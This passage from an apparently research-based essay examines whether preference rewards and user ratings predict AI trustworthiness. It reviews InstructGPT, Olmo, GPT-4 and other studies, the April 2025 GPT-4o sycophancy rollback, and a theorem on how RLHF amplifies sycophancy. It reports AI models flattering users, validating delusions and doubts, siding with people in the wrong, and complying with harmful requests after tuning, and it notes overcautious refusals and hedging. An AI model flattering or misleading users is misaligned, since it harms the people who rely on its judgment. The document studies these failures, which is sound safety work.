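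We can't assume that the gains were similar, because the training settings differed a lot. In PPO, the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, was 200 times lower for the two largest models than for the smallest. It was also at least 50 times lower than the rates Havrilla and colleagues used on the same kind of task. Havrilla's team found it critical to process at least 128 examples per update, whereas Li and colleagues list batch sizes of one to four. Even if those figures are per processor, the total was only 16. PPO made the larger models' answers more predictable, but it may not have raised the reward by much.

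Li and colleagues could have obtained the missing numbers with little extra work. They already had the reward model and all 16 versions of the models, and needed only to score every version's answers to the same set of ordinary prompts.

Even then, the data would have been thin. There were eight runs of PPO or DPO, but only four starting models, and the two runs from each model shared everything that SFT had done to it. If ρ is the correlation between two runs from the same model, the usual correction is

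effective number of runs = 8 / (1 + ρ)

At ρ = 0.8, the eight runs provide about as much information as 4.4 independent ones. The true figure is probably lower, because the runs also shared a dataset and three of the four models belonged to one family. With four independent runs, even a correlation of 0.92, as in the colon cancer trials, would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.35 to 0.998. With eight, the interval would be from 0.61 to 0.99.

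The study does provide enough counterexamples to rule out the simplest version of the claim, that tuning a model on general human preferences makes it more trustworthy in every respect. If the reward rose in these runs, as it normally does in preference tuning, the increase accompanied fewer failures to recognize wrong actions, more privacy leaks and roughly unchanged toxicity. A preference score would therefore need separate validation for each trust dimension.

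### Old models and one dataset

The models date from 2023 and are very small by current standards. Li and colleagues expected similar trends in larger models, because earlier research had found that larger models are not inherently more trustworthy. But that research measured how trustworthy models are, not how much tuning changes them. A large model could start out as biased as a small one and respond quite differently to the same training. *Aligning to What?* provides some evidence from a newer model of similar size, Llama 3 8B. DPO and two related methods mostly left it as biased against African Americans as before, or made it more biased.

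All the runs also used the same dataset, which in drug-trial terms is a very narrow class of intervention. Li and colleagues deliberately chose general-purpose data. They note that some commercial developers add safety labels to their preference data, and a model tuned on such data might well refuse to agree with stereotypes.

Some results were sensitive to details of the study and changed between the first and final versions of the paper. In the first version, Li and colleagues found that DPO made machine ethics worse and improved toxicity and privacy. In the final version, DPO improved ethics, made privacy worse and left toxicity about the same. The first version also reported large effects on toxicity when the system prompt invited rude answers. Pythia-2.8B's toxicity score went from 0.49 to 0.64 after PPO and to 0.42 after DPO. The final version reported negligible changes under the same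 kind of prompt. Bias rose and truthfulness fell in both versions, so those two findings are more robust than the ones about privacy and ethics. They are also the two that came mostly from SFT.

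## Whether the mixed pattern holds in other models

OpenAI's InstructGPT models, forerunners of ChatGPT, are the main counterexample to the idea that preference tuning generally makes models less trustworthy. OpenAI trained them in 2022 with the same steps Li and colleagues used, SFT followed by PPO, but truthfulness rose instead of falling.

### InstructGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors after testing how well candidates spotted harmful text. The contractors wrote example answers for SFT and ranked other answers, four to nine at a time, to train a reward model. The researchers then ran two versions of PPO. The second, PPO-ptx, also continued training the model on GPT-3's original training text, and InstructGPT usually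 refers to this version.

Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They also preferred the smallest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the largest GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many parameters. The table gives results for the largest InstructGPT model.

| Measure | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters' preference | Lowest | Middle | Highest | About the same as PPO |
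| True and informative answers on TruthfulQA | 25.1% | 27.1% | 75.2% | 68.9% |
| Toxicity when told to be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.205 | 0.196 |
| Toxicity with no instruction | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.228 | 0.234 |
| Toxicity when told to be offensive | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.427 | 0.400 |
| Evenness between paired sentences (1 = no bias) | 0.410 | 0.241 | 0.326 | 0.413 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |

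Truthfulness improved most. Between SFT and PPO, the share of true and informative answers rose along with the preference score in three separate runs, one at each model size. On tasks such as summarizing, where the answer should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

Several differences could explain why Li and colleagues found the opposite. Their models had to repeat one of several options, whereas OpenAI's wrote short answers of their own, so a loss of skill at multiple choice couldn't lower the score. OpenAI's models also learned from answers people had written, and the largest was 25 times the size of Llama-7B. Weaker optimization doesn't seem to be the reason, since OpenAI's penalty weight of 0.02 corresponds to a β of 50, which is a looser constraint than the β of 20 that Li and colleagues used. A better reward model doesn't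 seem to be the reason either, because OpenAI's matched new raters' choices only about 70% of the time.

InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, about as many with no instruction, and more when told to be offensive. So the model had mainly become better at following instructions, including bad ones. This fits the compliance explanation that Li and colleagues gave for their own results.

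Bias did not improve. The test pairs sentences that differ only in a detail such as a name typical of one ethnic group, and an unbiased model should assign both the same probability. As in the smaller models, SFT made the model much more biased by this measure. PPO reversed part of the increase, and PPO-ptx reversed all of it. But the test measures only how strongly a model favors one sentence over the other, and Ouyang and colleagues found no clear pattern in which sentences it favored.

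Scores on several standard benchmarks fell too, which the researchers called an "alignment tax". They tried to avoid it in the smallest model by making the KL penalty up to 100 times stronger, which lowers β from 50 to 0.5. The reward dropped a lot, but the benchmark scores still didn't fully recover. Training on the original text worked better and reduced raters' preference only slightly.

Mixing pretraining data into PPO training made the smallest model less truthful, though. Its PPO version gave true answers to 54.6% of the TruthfulQA questions, and its PPO-ptx version, which was trained with the added data, to only 29.7%, slightly below GPT-3 of the same size. Yet Ouyang and colleagues report that adding the data made no large difference to raters' preferences. Applied to whole models, Prentice's condition requires models with equal preference scores to be equally truthful, and these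 two come close to violating it directly.

The truthfulness test can mislead as well. When the researchers told the 6-billion-parameter PPO model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was certain, 92.8% of its answers counted as true but only 18.7% were both true and informative.

### What OpenAI told its raters

During training, OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, it put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". Raters could still favor a much more helpful answer if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the task did not involve a high-stakes subject such as legal advice.

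InstructGPT therefore involves two different preference scores. The reward model was trained on the helpfulness-first rankings, while the 85% comes from raters who put truth and safety first. The second score partly includes the outcome for which it might be a surrogate, much as disease-free survival counts deaths. It should be more informative about truthfulness than a thumbs-up rate, because users aren't instructed to check the facts before clicking thumbs-up.

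Truthfulness rose even though the training rankings put helpfulness first. One likely reason is that false answers are often unhelpful, and raters can see this when they have the facts in front of them, as they do when judging a summary. The instructions also asked raters to consider truthfulness, but to give it less weight. Rankings from raters who didn't know the facts and had no such instructions might well have produced a less truthful model.

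Instructions to raters can also have side effects. When a user asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that there was no way to predict the result accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this was partly because they had told raters to reward humility, so the reward model learned to give hedged answers higher scores.

Changing the rating instructions changes the surrogate, even if the raters and the training method stay the same. Evidence that the old score predicted truthfulness then supports the new score only by analogy.

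### Overconfidence after tuning

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives an 80% probability are correct 80% of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that GPT-4 was highly calibrated before post-training and significantly less so afterward, on a subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Post-training includes SFT and RLHF, and the report doesn't separate their effects.

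GPT-4's TruthfulQA score improved a lot over the same period, although OpenAI did not check whether questions from the test had leaked into the post-training data. So truthfulness can improve while calibration gets worse, even though the two are closely related.

The exact solution of the tuning objective shows how this can happen. Suppose a model gives answer A a 60% probability and answer B 40%, odds of 1.5 to 1, and these probabilities are correct. Raters slightly prefer A, by 0.2 on the reward scale. At β = 10, tuning multiplies the odds by exp(10 × 0.2), or about 7.4, which raises them to about 11 to 1. The model now gives A a 92% probability, although the correct probability is still 60%.

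If that is the main cause, a simple remedy is to divide the logarithm of the odds by a fixed number, called the temperature, which undoes some of the exaggeration. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reports a quick experiment in which a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the calibration of an RLHF model on several tests. In the example, it would bring the 92% down to 72%. The same paper warns that more intensive training might do damage that this adjustment can't repair. The adjustment also corrects only the model's internal probabilities, while a chatbot's user sees the wording of the answer, which may sound just as sure as before.

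Rewards other than preferences can also change calibration. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026), a separate group trained versions of one 7-billion-parameter model on math problems. The reinforcement learning rewarded only correct final answers. Before it started reasoning, the model trained this way was on average more confident about problems it would fail than about ones it would solve. Its confidence after reasoning was useful, since taking a vote among only the most confident tenth of its attempts raised accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%. The same filter lowered accuracy for the SFT version.

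*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes much of the problem to what developers measure. Most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so a model that guesses confidently never scores worse than one that admits uncertainty.

### Safety after each stage of training

Most companies release only the finished model, but the developers of Olmo 3, an open model family, also published the intermediate versions. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes two branches, Instruct for ordinary chat and Think for long reasoning, each of which went through SFT, preference tuning and reinforcement learning.

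Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, sent every 7-billion-parameter version harmful requests from two benchmarks, SORRY-Bench (436 prompts) and AILuminate (1,200 prompts). An AI judge counted the answers that gave real help with the request. The table shows how the share of unsafe answers changed at each step.

| Branch and step | What the step uses | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
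|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct, base model to SFT | Example answers | 39.0% to 3.0% | 35.4% to 4.8% |
| Instruct, SFT to DPO | Preferences | 3.0% to 5.3% | 4.8% to 8.9% |
| Instruct, DPO to RL | Rewards | 5.3% to 3.9% | 8.9% to 9.8% |
| Think, base model to SFT | Example answers | 39.0% to 8.9% | 35.4% to 13.8% |
| Think, SFT to DPO | Preferences | 8.9% to 12.2% | 13.8% to 18.2% |
| Think, DPO to RL | Rewards | 12.2% to 7.6% | 18.2% to 15.3% |

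SFT made the models far safer, and DPO then made them somewhat less safe in all four comparisons, while the preference score implied by DPO's training pairs very probably rose. In the Instruct branch, unsafe answers rose only from 13 to 23 on SORRY-Bench, which could be partly chance, but from about 58 to 107 on AILuminate, which is hard to explain by chance. A second judge, which classed many more answers as harmful, also recorded an increase after DPO in both branches.

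This is nearly the reverse of the five-dimension experiment, where SFT caused most of the harm. The difference probably comes from the training data. Olmo's general SFT data included examples from a safety collection called WildGuardMix, which *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) removed when building its own safety training. Li and colleagues' models imitated general conversations instead. Neither SFT nor DPO seems safe or harmful in itself.

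The choice of reward matters at least as much. Olmo's developers also released five versions trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. On SORRY-Bench, the base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time, compared with 10.3% for the version trained on following instructions and 55.7% for the one trained on general tasks.

Tülu 3, an earlier open project, followed DPO with reinforcement learning that rewarded answers a program could check, such as solutions to math problems. According to *Tulu 3* (2024), the average across all benchmarks rose slightly in this step, from 64.4 to 64.8 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 75.9 to 76.0 for the 70-billion-parameter model. But the average over six safety tests fell, from 87.2 to 85.5 for the smaller model and from 89.0 to 88.3 for the larger one.

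Sometimes a preference score improves and safety doesn't change. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports three failed attempts to use DPO to stop a small Brazilian-Portuguese model from complying with harmful requests, one of them with about 28,400 pairs of harmless and harmful answers. The paper warns that DPO "can train perfectly and change behavior by zero". This can happen because DPO's training accuracy counts how often the model favors the better answer over the worse one more than it did before training. If a model's chance of complying falls from 99% to 98%, it has moved in the right direction on that pair, but a user will hardly notice.

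### Reasoning models

Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, compared models trained to reason step by step with ordinary instruction-tuned ones. They tested safety, toxicity, stereotyping, machine ethics, privacy and the handling of questions about recent events, in models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Developers had trained the reasoning models by SFT on written-out reasoning, by a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, or by distillation, where a model learns from a stronger one's output.

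| Test with a neutral prompt | Instruction-tuned | SFT | GRPO | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 17.7% | 41.9% | 31.4% | 20.3% |
| Stereotyped answers | 4.9% | 4.5% | 14.4% | 10.5% |
| Accuracy on ethics questions | 59.1% | 25.7% | 53.3% | 52.5% |
| Refusals on ethics questions | 0.5% | 82.7% | 15.8% | 32.0% |

In the GRPO column, the reward was success at reasoning, for example a correct answer to a math problem, and no rater compared the models' answers for quality. These results show that toxicity and stereotyping can get worse when developers optimize a score that measures neither. They don't add to the evidence against preference scores, because a gain in preference might not have had the same effect.

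The comparison isn't fully controlled either. One of the GRPO models, DeepScaleR, started from a distilled reasoning model, but Kini and colleagues compared it with an instruction-tuned one, so its results combine the effects of distillation and GRPO. Some of the harm may come from using a reasoning mode rather than from training. Latif and colleagues switched reasoning on and off in the Qwen3 models without changing their parameters. Models of all four sizes gave more unsafe answers with reasoning on, although the difference at the largest size could be chance.

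The paper's summary figure can mislead because it shows trustworthiness falling on all six dimensions, although no single kind of training produced all six declines. The safety bar comes from distilled models, the stereotyping bar from GRPO models and the other four from SFT models. When the prompt included examples of refusal, SFT models leaked private details 82.7% of the time, compared with 22.4% for instruction-tuned models. The figure shows this as a sharp drop in privacy but leaves out the large improvement in distilled models, which leaked private details only 5.1% of the time under the same conditions.

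Kini and colleagues suggest using KL divergence from the instruction-tuned model as a warning sign, since the models that had moved furthest from it tended to have the worst results. This is in effect another surrogate, and it also has exceptions. On the neutral toxicity prompts, the divergence was similar for their GRPO example (346) and their distilled one (357), but average toxicity rose by almost 14 percentage points in the GRPO models and by under 3 in the distilled ones.

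### A separate score for harm

GPT-4's developers found that after RLHF their models could still give advice on committing crimes and could also refuse innocent requests, partly because the instructions to raters had been too vague. So they added a second reward for safety instead of relying on general preferences alone. A GPT-4 classifier used written rules to label each answer as, for example, a proper refusal, a rambling refusal or disallowed content. Training rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones.

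OpenAI reports that GPT-4, trained with this extra reward and other safety measures, was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. On a standard test, it wrote toxic text in 0.73% of cases, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. The two models differ in many other ways, so we can't say how much of the improvement came from the extra reward. Raters preferred GPT-4's answers to GPT-3.5's on 70.2% of prompts, but this score couldn't have reflected the improvement because OpenAI had removed prompts with disallowed or sensitive content from the comparison.

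Combining a harm score with a helpfulness score requires deciding how much each should count. The three hypothetical models in this table show why a fixed weight is risky.

| Model | Helpfulness reward | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 2% |
| B | 1.6 | 4% |
| C | 2.4 | 12% |

If each percentage point of harm lowers the total by 0.05, the totals are 0.9, 1.4 and 1.8, so training would favor C. C gives three times as many harmful answers as B, but its extra helpfulness outweighs the added penalty.

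Safe RLHF, a method that Dai and colleagues published in 2024, treats harm as a constraint instead. Developers set a limit d on the average harm, and training maximizes

average helpfulness − λ × (average harm − d)

where λ, the price of harm, is not fixed. It goes up whenever harm is above the limit and comes down when harm is below it. With a limit of 5% in the example, the price would keep rising while training favored C. Above 0.1 per percentage point, B overtakes C, and B is the most helpful model within the limit. Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, extends the idea to several objectives at once. His method maximizes one of them and keeps each of the others above a threshold that the developer chooses.

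A constraint stops a treatment from improving the surrogate while doing harm elsewhere, but only if someone has thought to score that harm. The harm score is also usually a model's judgment, so it needs validating too.

In a study by Latif and colleagues, a safety reward failed to predict which training method made the model safer. They tuned a small reasoning model, VibeThinker-3B, to refuse harmful requests and help with harmless ones, using rewards from an AI judge. With GRPO, the reward averaged 0.855 out of 1 during training, but unsafe responses in the final test fell only from 15.4% to 15.2%. Another method tried random changes to the model's parameters and moved toward those that scored well, while staying close to the starting model. Its training reward averaged less than 0.8, yet it cut unsafe responses to 9.9% with almost no loss in math accuracy.

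The same AI judge scored both the training and the test, so a change of judge can't explain the mismatch. But the training prompts included a safety instruction that the test prompts didn't, and GRPO used a different and larger set of requests. The researchers also ran each method only once. A higher reward in one training setup is weak evidence of which method will do better in another.

### Whose preferences

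In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested how much the choice of raters matters. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot answers to gender-related prompts on toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness. Raters disagreed with one another on about 85% of the answers. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did.

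The researchers then trained seven models with DPO on ratings from one group at a time, using the same number of ratings from each. Models trained on ratings from liberal, White or female participants improved by 3.4 to 5.0 percentage points more than those trained on ratings from conservative, Black or male participants. These gaps are modest and concern only toxicity and emotional awareness.

How the researchers processed the ratings also mattered. Keeping every rating, even when raters disagreed, reduced toxicity about 53% more than using only the majority's rating. A five-point scale reduced it about 22% more than a choice between two options. Ali and colleagues conclude that such technical choices have stronger effects than the choice of raters, but the figures aren't directly comparable because those for rater choice are in percentage points and these are relative changes.

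A majority vote gives a narrow split and a unanimous verdict the same label. If two of three raters find an answer harmless and the third finds it toxic, the answer enters the training data as harmless, and the reward cannot reflect the third rater's objection.

Answers with qualities that raters like can also have qualities that developers want to avoid. Of the answers that participants rated as emotionally aware, they also rated 20.8% as toxic and 33.5% as stereotypically biased. Training a model to sound more emotionally aware could therefore also reinforce some toxic and biased answers.

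## The GPT-4o update that users liked and OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and four days later began withdrawing it. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. Yet it had done well when OpenAI tested it with real users. Most of what outsiders know about the episode comes from two OpenAI accounts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2.

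### The checks before launch

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. For each one, it tested many small training changes separately, combined the promising ones in a single model and evaluated the result. The training reward combined several signals, such as whether an answer was correct, whether it was safe and whether users liked it. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations with a user.

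| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Math, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, on fixed prompts | Generally good |
| A/B test | Ratings, side-by-side choices and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |
| Expert testers | Long conversations with the model | Some felt it was slightly off, especially in tone and style |
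| Sycophancy test | Nothing, because the release process had no such test | None |

OpenAI's guidelines for its models already discouraged sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. But OpenAI had not turned this work into a release test. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users.

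The company chose to rely on favorable numbers over the impressions of a few testers. According to a New York Times investigation, as summarized in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns, but the company overruled them when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back.

The A/B test was not a fully independent check, because the update's training rewarded answers that would get a thumbs-up and OpenAI's A/B tests normally count thumbs-up ratings. A better rating would partly show that the training had worked as designed.

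OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. It watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

In its first account, OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A thumbs-up usually records how someone feels about an answer just after reading it, before they have acted on any advice in it. In colon cancer, too, relapse measured at one year was a much less useful surrogate than relapse measured at three years.

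### What OpenAI knows and what it suspects

OpenAI has direct knowledge of its own decisions, so there is little reason to doubt that it added the new reward, saw good test results, had no sycophancy test and launched anyway. Its explanation of why the model became sycophantic, which it calls an "early assessment", is much less certain. OpenAI says each change looked beneficial alone, but together they may have made the model sycophantic by weakening the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It thinks user feedback probably made this worse, because that feedback sometimes favors agreeable answers. Memory increased sycophancy in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

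Training the same update without the thumbs-up reward and comparing the two models would test this explanation, but OpenAI has not published such a comparison. It also hasn't said how much users' approval rose in the A/B test or how much more sycophantic the model became. The episode looks like the surrogate paradox, with approval up and behavior worse, but without these figures it can't be used as a data point in a trial-level validation.

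We also don't know how much harm the update did. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* reports that the New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases are not tied to the April update alone, and we can't tell from the count how many of the crises would have happened without the chatbot.

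### Experiments with agreeable advice

Better evidence about how sycophancy affects people comes from randomized experiments. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first tested 11 language models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the community had decided the poster was in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. One person asked whether it was all right to have hung their trash on a tree in a park without bins. According to The Decoder, GPT-4o called their intention to clean up "commendable", while the top Reddit reply pointed out that visitors are supposed to take their trash home.

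Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being in one of four such disputes and read a reply that either supported them or agreed with the Reddit verdict. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot set up to be either sycophantic or not. The sycophantic chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do.

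The table shows how much the sycophantic replies changed participants' answers, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship | Rated quality of the reply | Likelihood of returning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral style | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labeled human or AI | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
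| Real conflict, live chat | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

A company choosing between the two chatbots by user ratings would have picked the sycophantic one in every experiment. Participants also trusted it more. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had read sycophantic replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

People often described the sycophantic replies as objective or fair, so they couldn't mark them down for flattery they didn't notice. Participants rated a reply lower when it was labeled as coming from an AI rather than a human, but the reply influenced their judgment about as much either way.

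The experiments measured intentions after a single session and compared approval with disapproval. They had no neutral group because participants often took neutral replies as approval. In the live chat, nobody established who was at fault. The researchers explain in a 2025 preprint, which covers two of the three experiments, that they deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts. Some participants who became less willing to apologize may therefore have had nothing to apologize for. The imagined disputes avoid this problem if one accepts the Reddit verdicts, and the effects there were larger.

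People don't always prefer agreement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) cites several studies in which systems that rarely challenge mistaken premises seemed less trustworthy. Perhaps people enjoy flattery but object when they can see the error it endorses, such as a wrong calculation.

### When training increases a behavior

If people sometimes prefer agreement, a reward learned from their choices may favor it too. Shapira and colleagues worked out exactly when training on such a reward makes a model more sycophantic.

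Take one prompt in which the user expresses a false belief. Let g be 1 if an answer agrees with the belief and 0 if it corrects it, and let r be the answer's reward. Ideal preference tuning weights each answer by exp(β × r), as before, and then divides by Z, the average weight over the starting model's answers. The theorem is

average g after tuning − average g before = Cov(g, exp(β × r)) / Z

Cov is the covariance over the starting model's answers, before any tuning. It is positive if the two quantities tend to be high together. Since Z is always positive, training increases agreement exactly when agreement covaries positively with the exponentially weighted reward.

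After tuning, the average of g is the starting model's average of g × exp(β × r), divided by Z. Before tuning, it is the starting model's average of g, which equals (average of g) × Z / Z. Subtracting the second from the first gives the average of a product minus the product of the averages, all divided by Z. This is the covariance of g and exp(β × r) under the starting model, divided by Z.

The proof does not assume that g represents agreement, so the theorem applies to any trust dimension that a developer can measure for each answer, such as toxicity or privacy leaks.

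When optimization pressure is weak, exp(β × r) is close to 1 + β × r, and the formula becomes

change in average g ≈ β × Cov(g, r)

For a behavior that an answer either shows or doesn't, this is positive when answers with the behavior have a higher average reward than answers without it. A developer can check that before training by scoring a sample of the starting model's answers.

### A worked example

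Suppose the starting model agrees with a user's false belief 30% of the time. Every agreeing answer gets a reward of 1.0, every correction gets 0.5, and β is 2.

| Answer | Share before | Reward | exp(2 × reward) | Share × weight | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | 30% | 1.0 | 7.39 | 2.22 | 54% |
| Corrects | 70% | 0.5 | 2.72 | 1.90 | 46% |

Z is the sum of the weighted shares, 4.12, and 2.22 / 4.12 is 54%. The theorem gives the same increase of 24 percentage points:

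0.30 × 0.70 × (7.39 − 2.72) / 4.12 = 0.24

The weak-pressure formula gives 2 × 0.30 × 0.70 × 0.5 = 0.21, which is fairly close. The average reward rises from 0.65 to 0.77. A developer who watched only the reward would see steady progress while the model went from usually correcting the user to usually agreeing.

How far agreement rises also depends on where it starts. With the same rewards, a model that agreed only 2% of the time would end up agreeing about 5% of the time, and one that never agreed would not change. A starting model that almost always states the facts, whatever the user believes, is therefore fairly safe from this effect, even with a biased reward.

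The example also shows how the new thumbs-up signal could have tipped GPT-4o into sycophancy, as OpenAI suspects. Say the primary reward scores corrections 0.4 higher than agreement, while thumbs-up ratings score agreement 0.6 higher. (OpenAI has not published its real weights or scores, so these numbers are invented.) If the primary reward has 80% of the weight, the combined advantage of agreement is

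0.2 × 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.4 = −0.20

and training makes the model correct users more often. At equal weights the advantage is 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = +0.10, and training makes it agree more often. The change of direction comes when thumbs-up ratings reach 40% of the weight. Several small changes could each leave the balance on the safe side and still cross that point together.

### Rare answers with very high scores

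Average rewards can be misleading when training optimizes more strongly for reward. Shapira and colleagues show that the direction of the change can reverse, because the exponential weight grows so fast that a few answers with very high scores can outweigh all the others.

Suppose that every correction scores 1, while agreeing answers score 0 nine times out of ten and 3 the tenth time, perhaps because the tenth is especially charming. Agreement then has a much lower average reward (0.3 against 1), so weak training reduces it. If the starting model agrees 30% of the time, tuning at β = 0.5 brings this down to 26%. At β = 2 it goes up to 70%, almost all of it the charming kind. A developer who found that light training made a model less sycophantic could not assume that more of the same training would continue the trend. (A high score can also stop reflecting what people want under strong pressure,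 which is a separate problem.)

A similar result holds for best-of-N, where the developer leaves the model as it is, draws N answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward. With U for the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than a given answer, the change is

change in average g = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

In the first worked example, where agreement always scores higher, best-of-N returns a correction only if all N answers are corrections. With N = 4, this happens 24% of the time (0.7⁴), so agreement rises from 30% to 76%.

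### How raters' preferences get into the reward

Optimization can only amplify a bias that the reward already has, so the bias must come from the comparisons. Shapira and colleagues credit the main finding about this bias to Sharma and others, who in 2023 studied which answers people prefer. People were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after the researchers adjusted for truthfulness and other qualities.

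Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can create a gap between the two groups. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' choices, the gap in average reward equals the average log-odds that the agreeing answer wins such a comparison. This isn't the same as asking which kind wins more often. Suppose that nine tenths of the agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, and the remaining tenth are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds are

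0.9 × log(0.60 / 0.40) + 0.1 × log(0.01 / 0.99) = −0.09

So the reward slightly favors correction, even though raters slightly favor agreement. A few strong rejections of terrible flattery can outweigh many mild preferences for flattery. When the Bradley-Terry model doesn't fit, the average log-odds can have the opposite sign from the reward gap. The paper constructs an example with four answers.

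Raters could favor agreement for two reasons. They may find it kinder or more supportive, even when they don't share the user's belief, or they may hold the same mistaken belief and so think the agreeing answer is correct. The second reason should matter most when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture, but haven't tested, that prompt writers' ratings produce more sycophantic models than ratings from independent people.

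If they are right, thumbs-up ratings are particularly risky to use as a reward, because the person rating an answer is nearly always the one who asked the question. But the contractors who rated answers for InstructGPT mostly had no personal stake in them, and OpenAI instructed them to consider whether the answers were true.

### How often rewards favor agreement

To see how common the bias is in practice, Shapira and colleagues took questions from TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and similar tests and added pressure from the user. In some prompts the user suggests a wrong answer, for example that muscle can turn into fat without exercise. In others the user doubts the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure.

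For each prompt, the researchers had a language model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Three public reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters and all trained on human comparisons, then scored all 128 answers. They call it reward tilt when agreeing answers get a higher average score than corrections.

The reward favored agreement on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models, regardless of size, and slightly higher when the user asked whether the model was sure. On most prompts the reward favored correction, and training on those prompts should make a model less sycophantic. That fits the rise in InstructGPT's truthfulness, which would be hard to explain if the reward generally favored agreement.

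They next applied best-of-N with a different language model. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic where the reward tilted toward agreement and less sycophantic where it tilted toward correction. The test shows that tilt measured on purpose-written answers can predict how another model's ordinary answers will change, which makes measuring tilt a practical check before training. The theorem itself didn't need confirming, because it is a mathematical result about ideal training.

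They also compared an SFT model with a version that other developers had tuned with PPO. The PPO version was more sycophantic over the full set of prompts, even though the tested rewards favored correction on most of them. Both findings can be true because a few large reward gaps in favor of agreement can outweigh many small gaps in favor of correction. But the developers may also have used a reward with a different bias, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the best-of-N test.

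The 30% to 40% figure is uncertain. The researchers got the two kinds of answer by telling the model either to support the user or to put accuracy first. The supportive answers may have scored higher because they sounded encouraging or confident, and the researchers did not control for length or sentiment. Some of the prompts are also harmless, such as one in which the user asks for the chatbot's favorite color and suggests blue. The reward models are small public ones, whereas companies often train on much larger private ones.

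### A penalty for agreeing

If the trouble is that agreement earns too much reward, the natural remedy is to subtract some. Shapira and colleagues calculated the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement on a given prompt:

penalty = (1/β) × log[average exp(β × r) of agreeing answers / average exp(β × r) of corrections]

If the formula gives a negative number, no penalty is needed. In the worked example, it gives (1/2) × log(7.39 / 2.72) = 0.5. Agreement then scores 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5, the same as correction, and the tuned model agrees 30% of the time, as it did before training.

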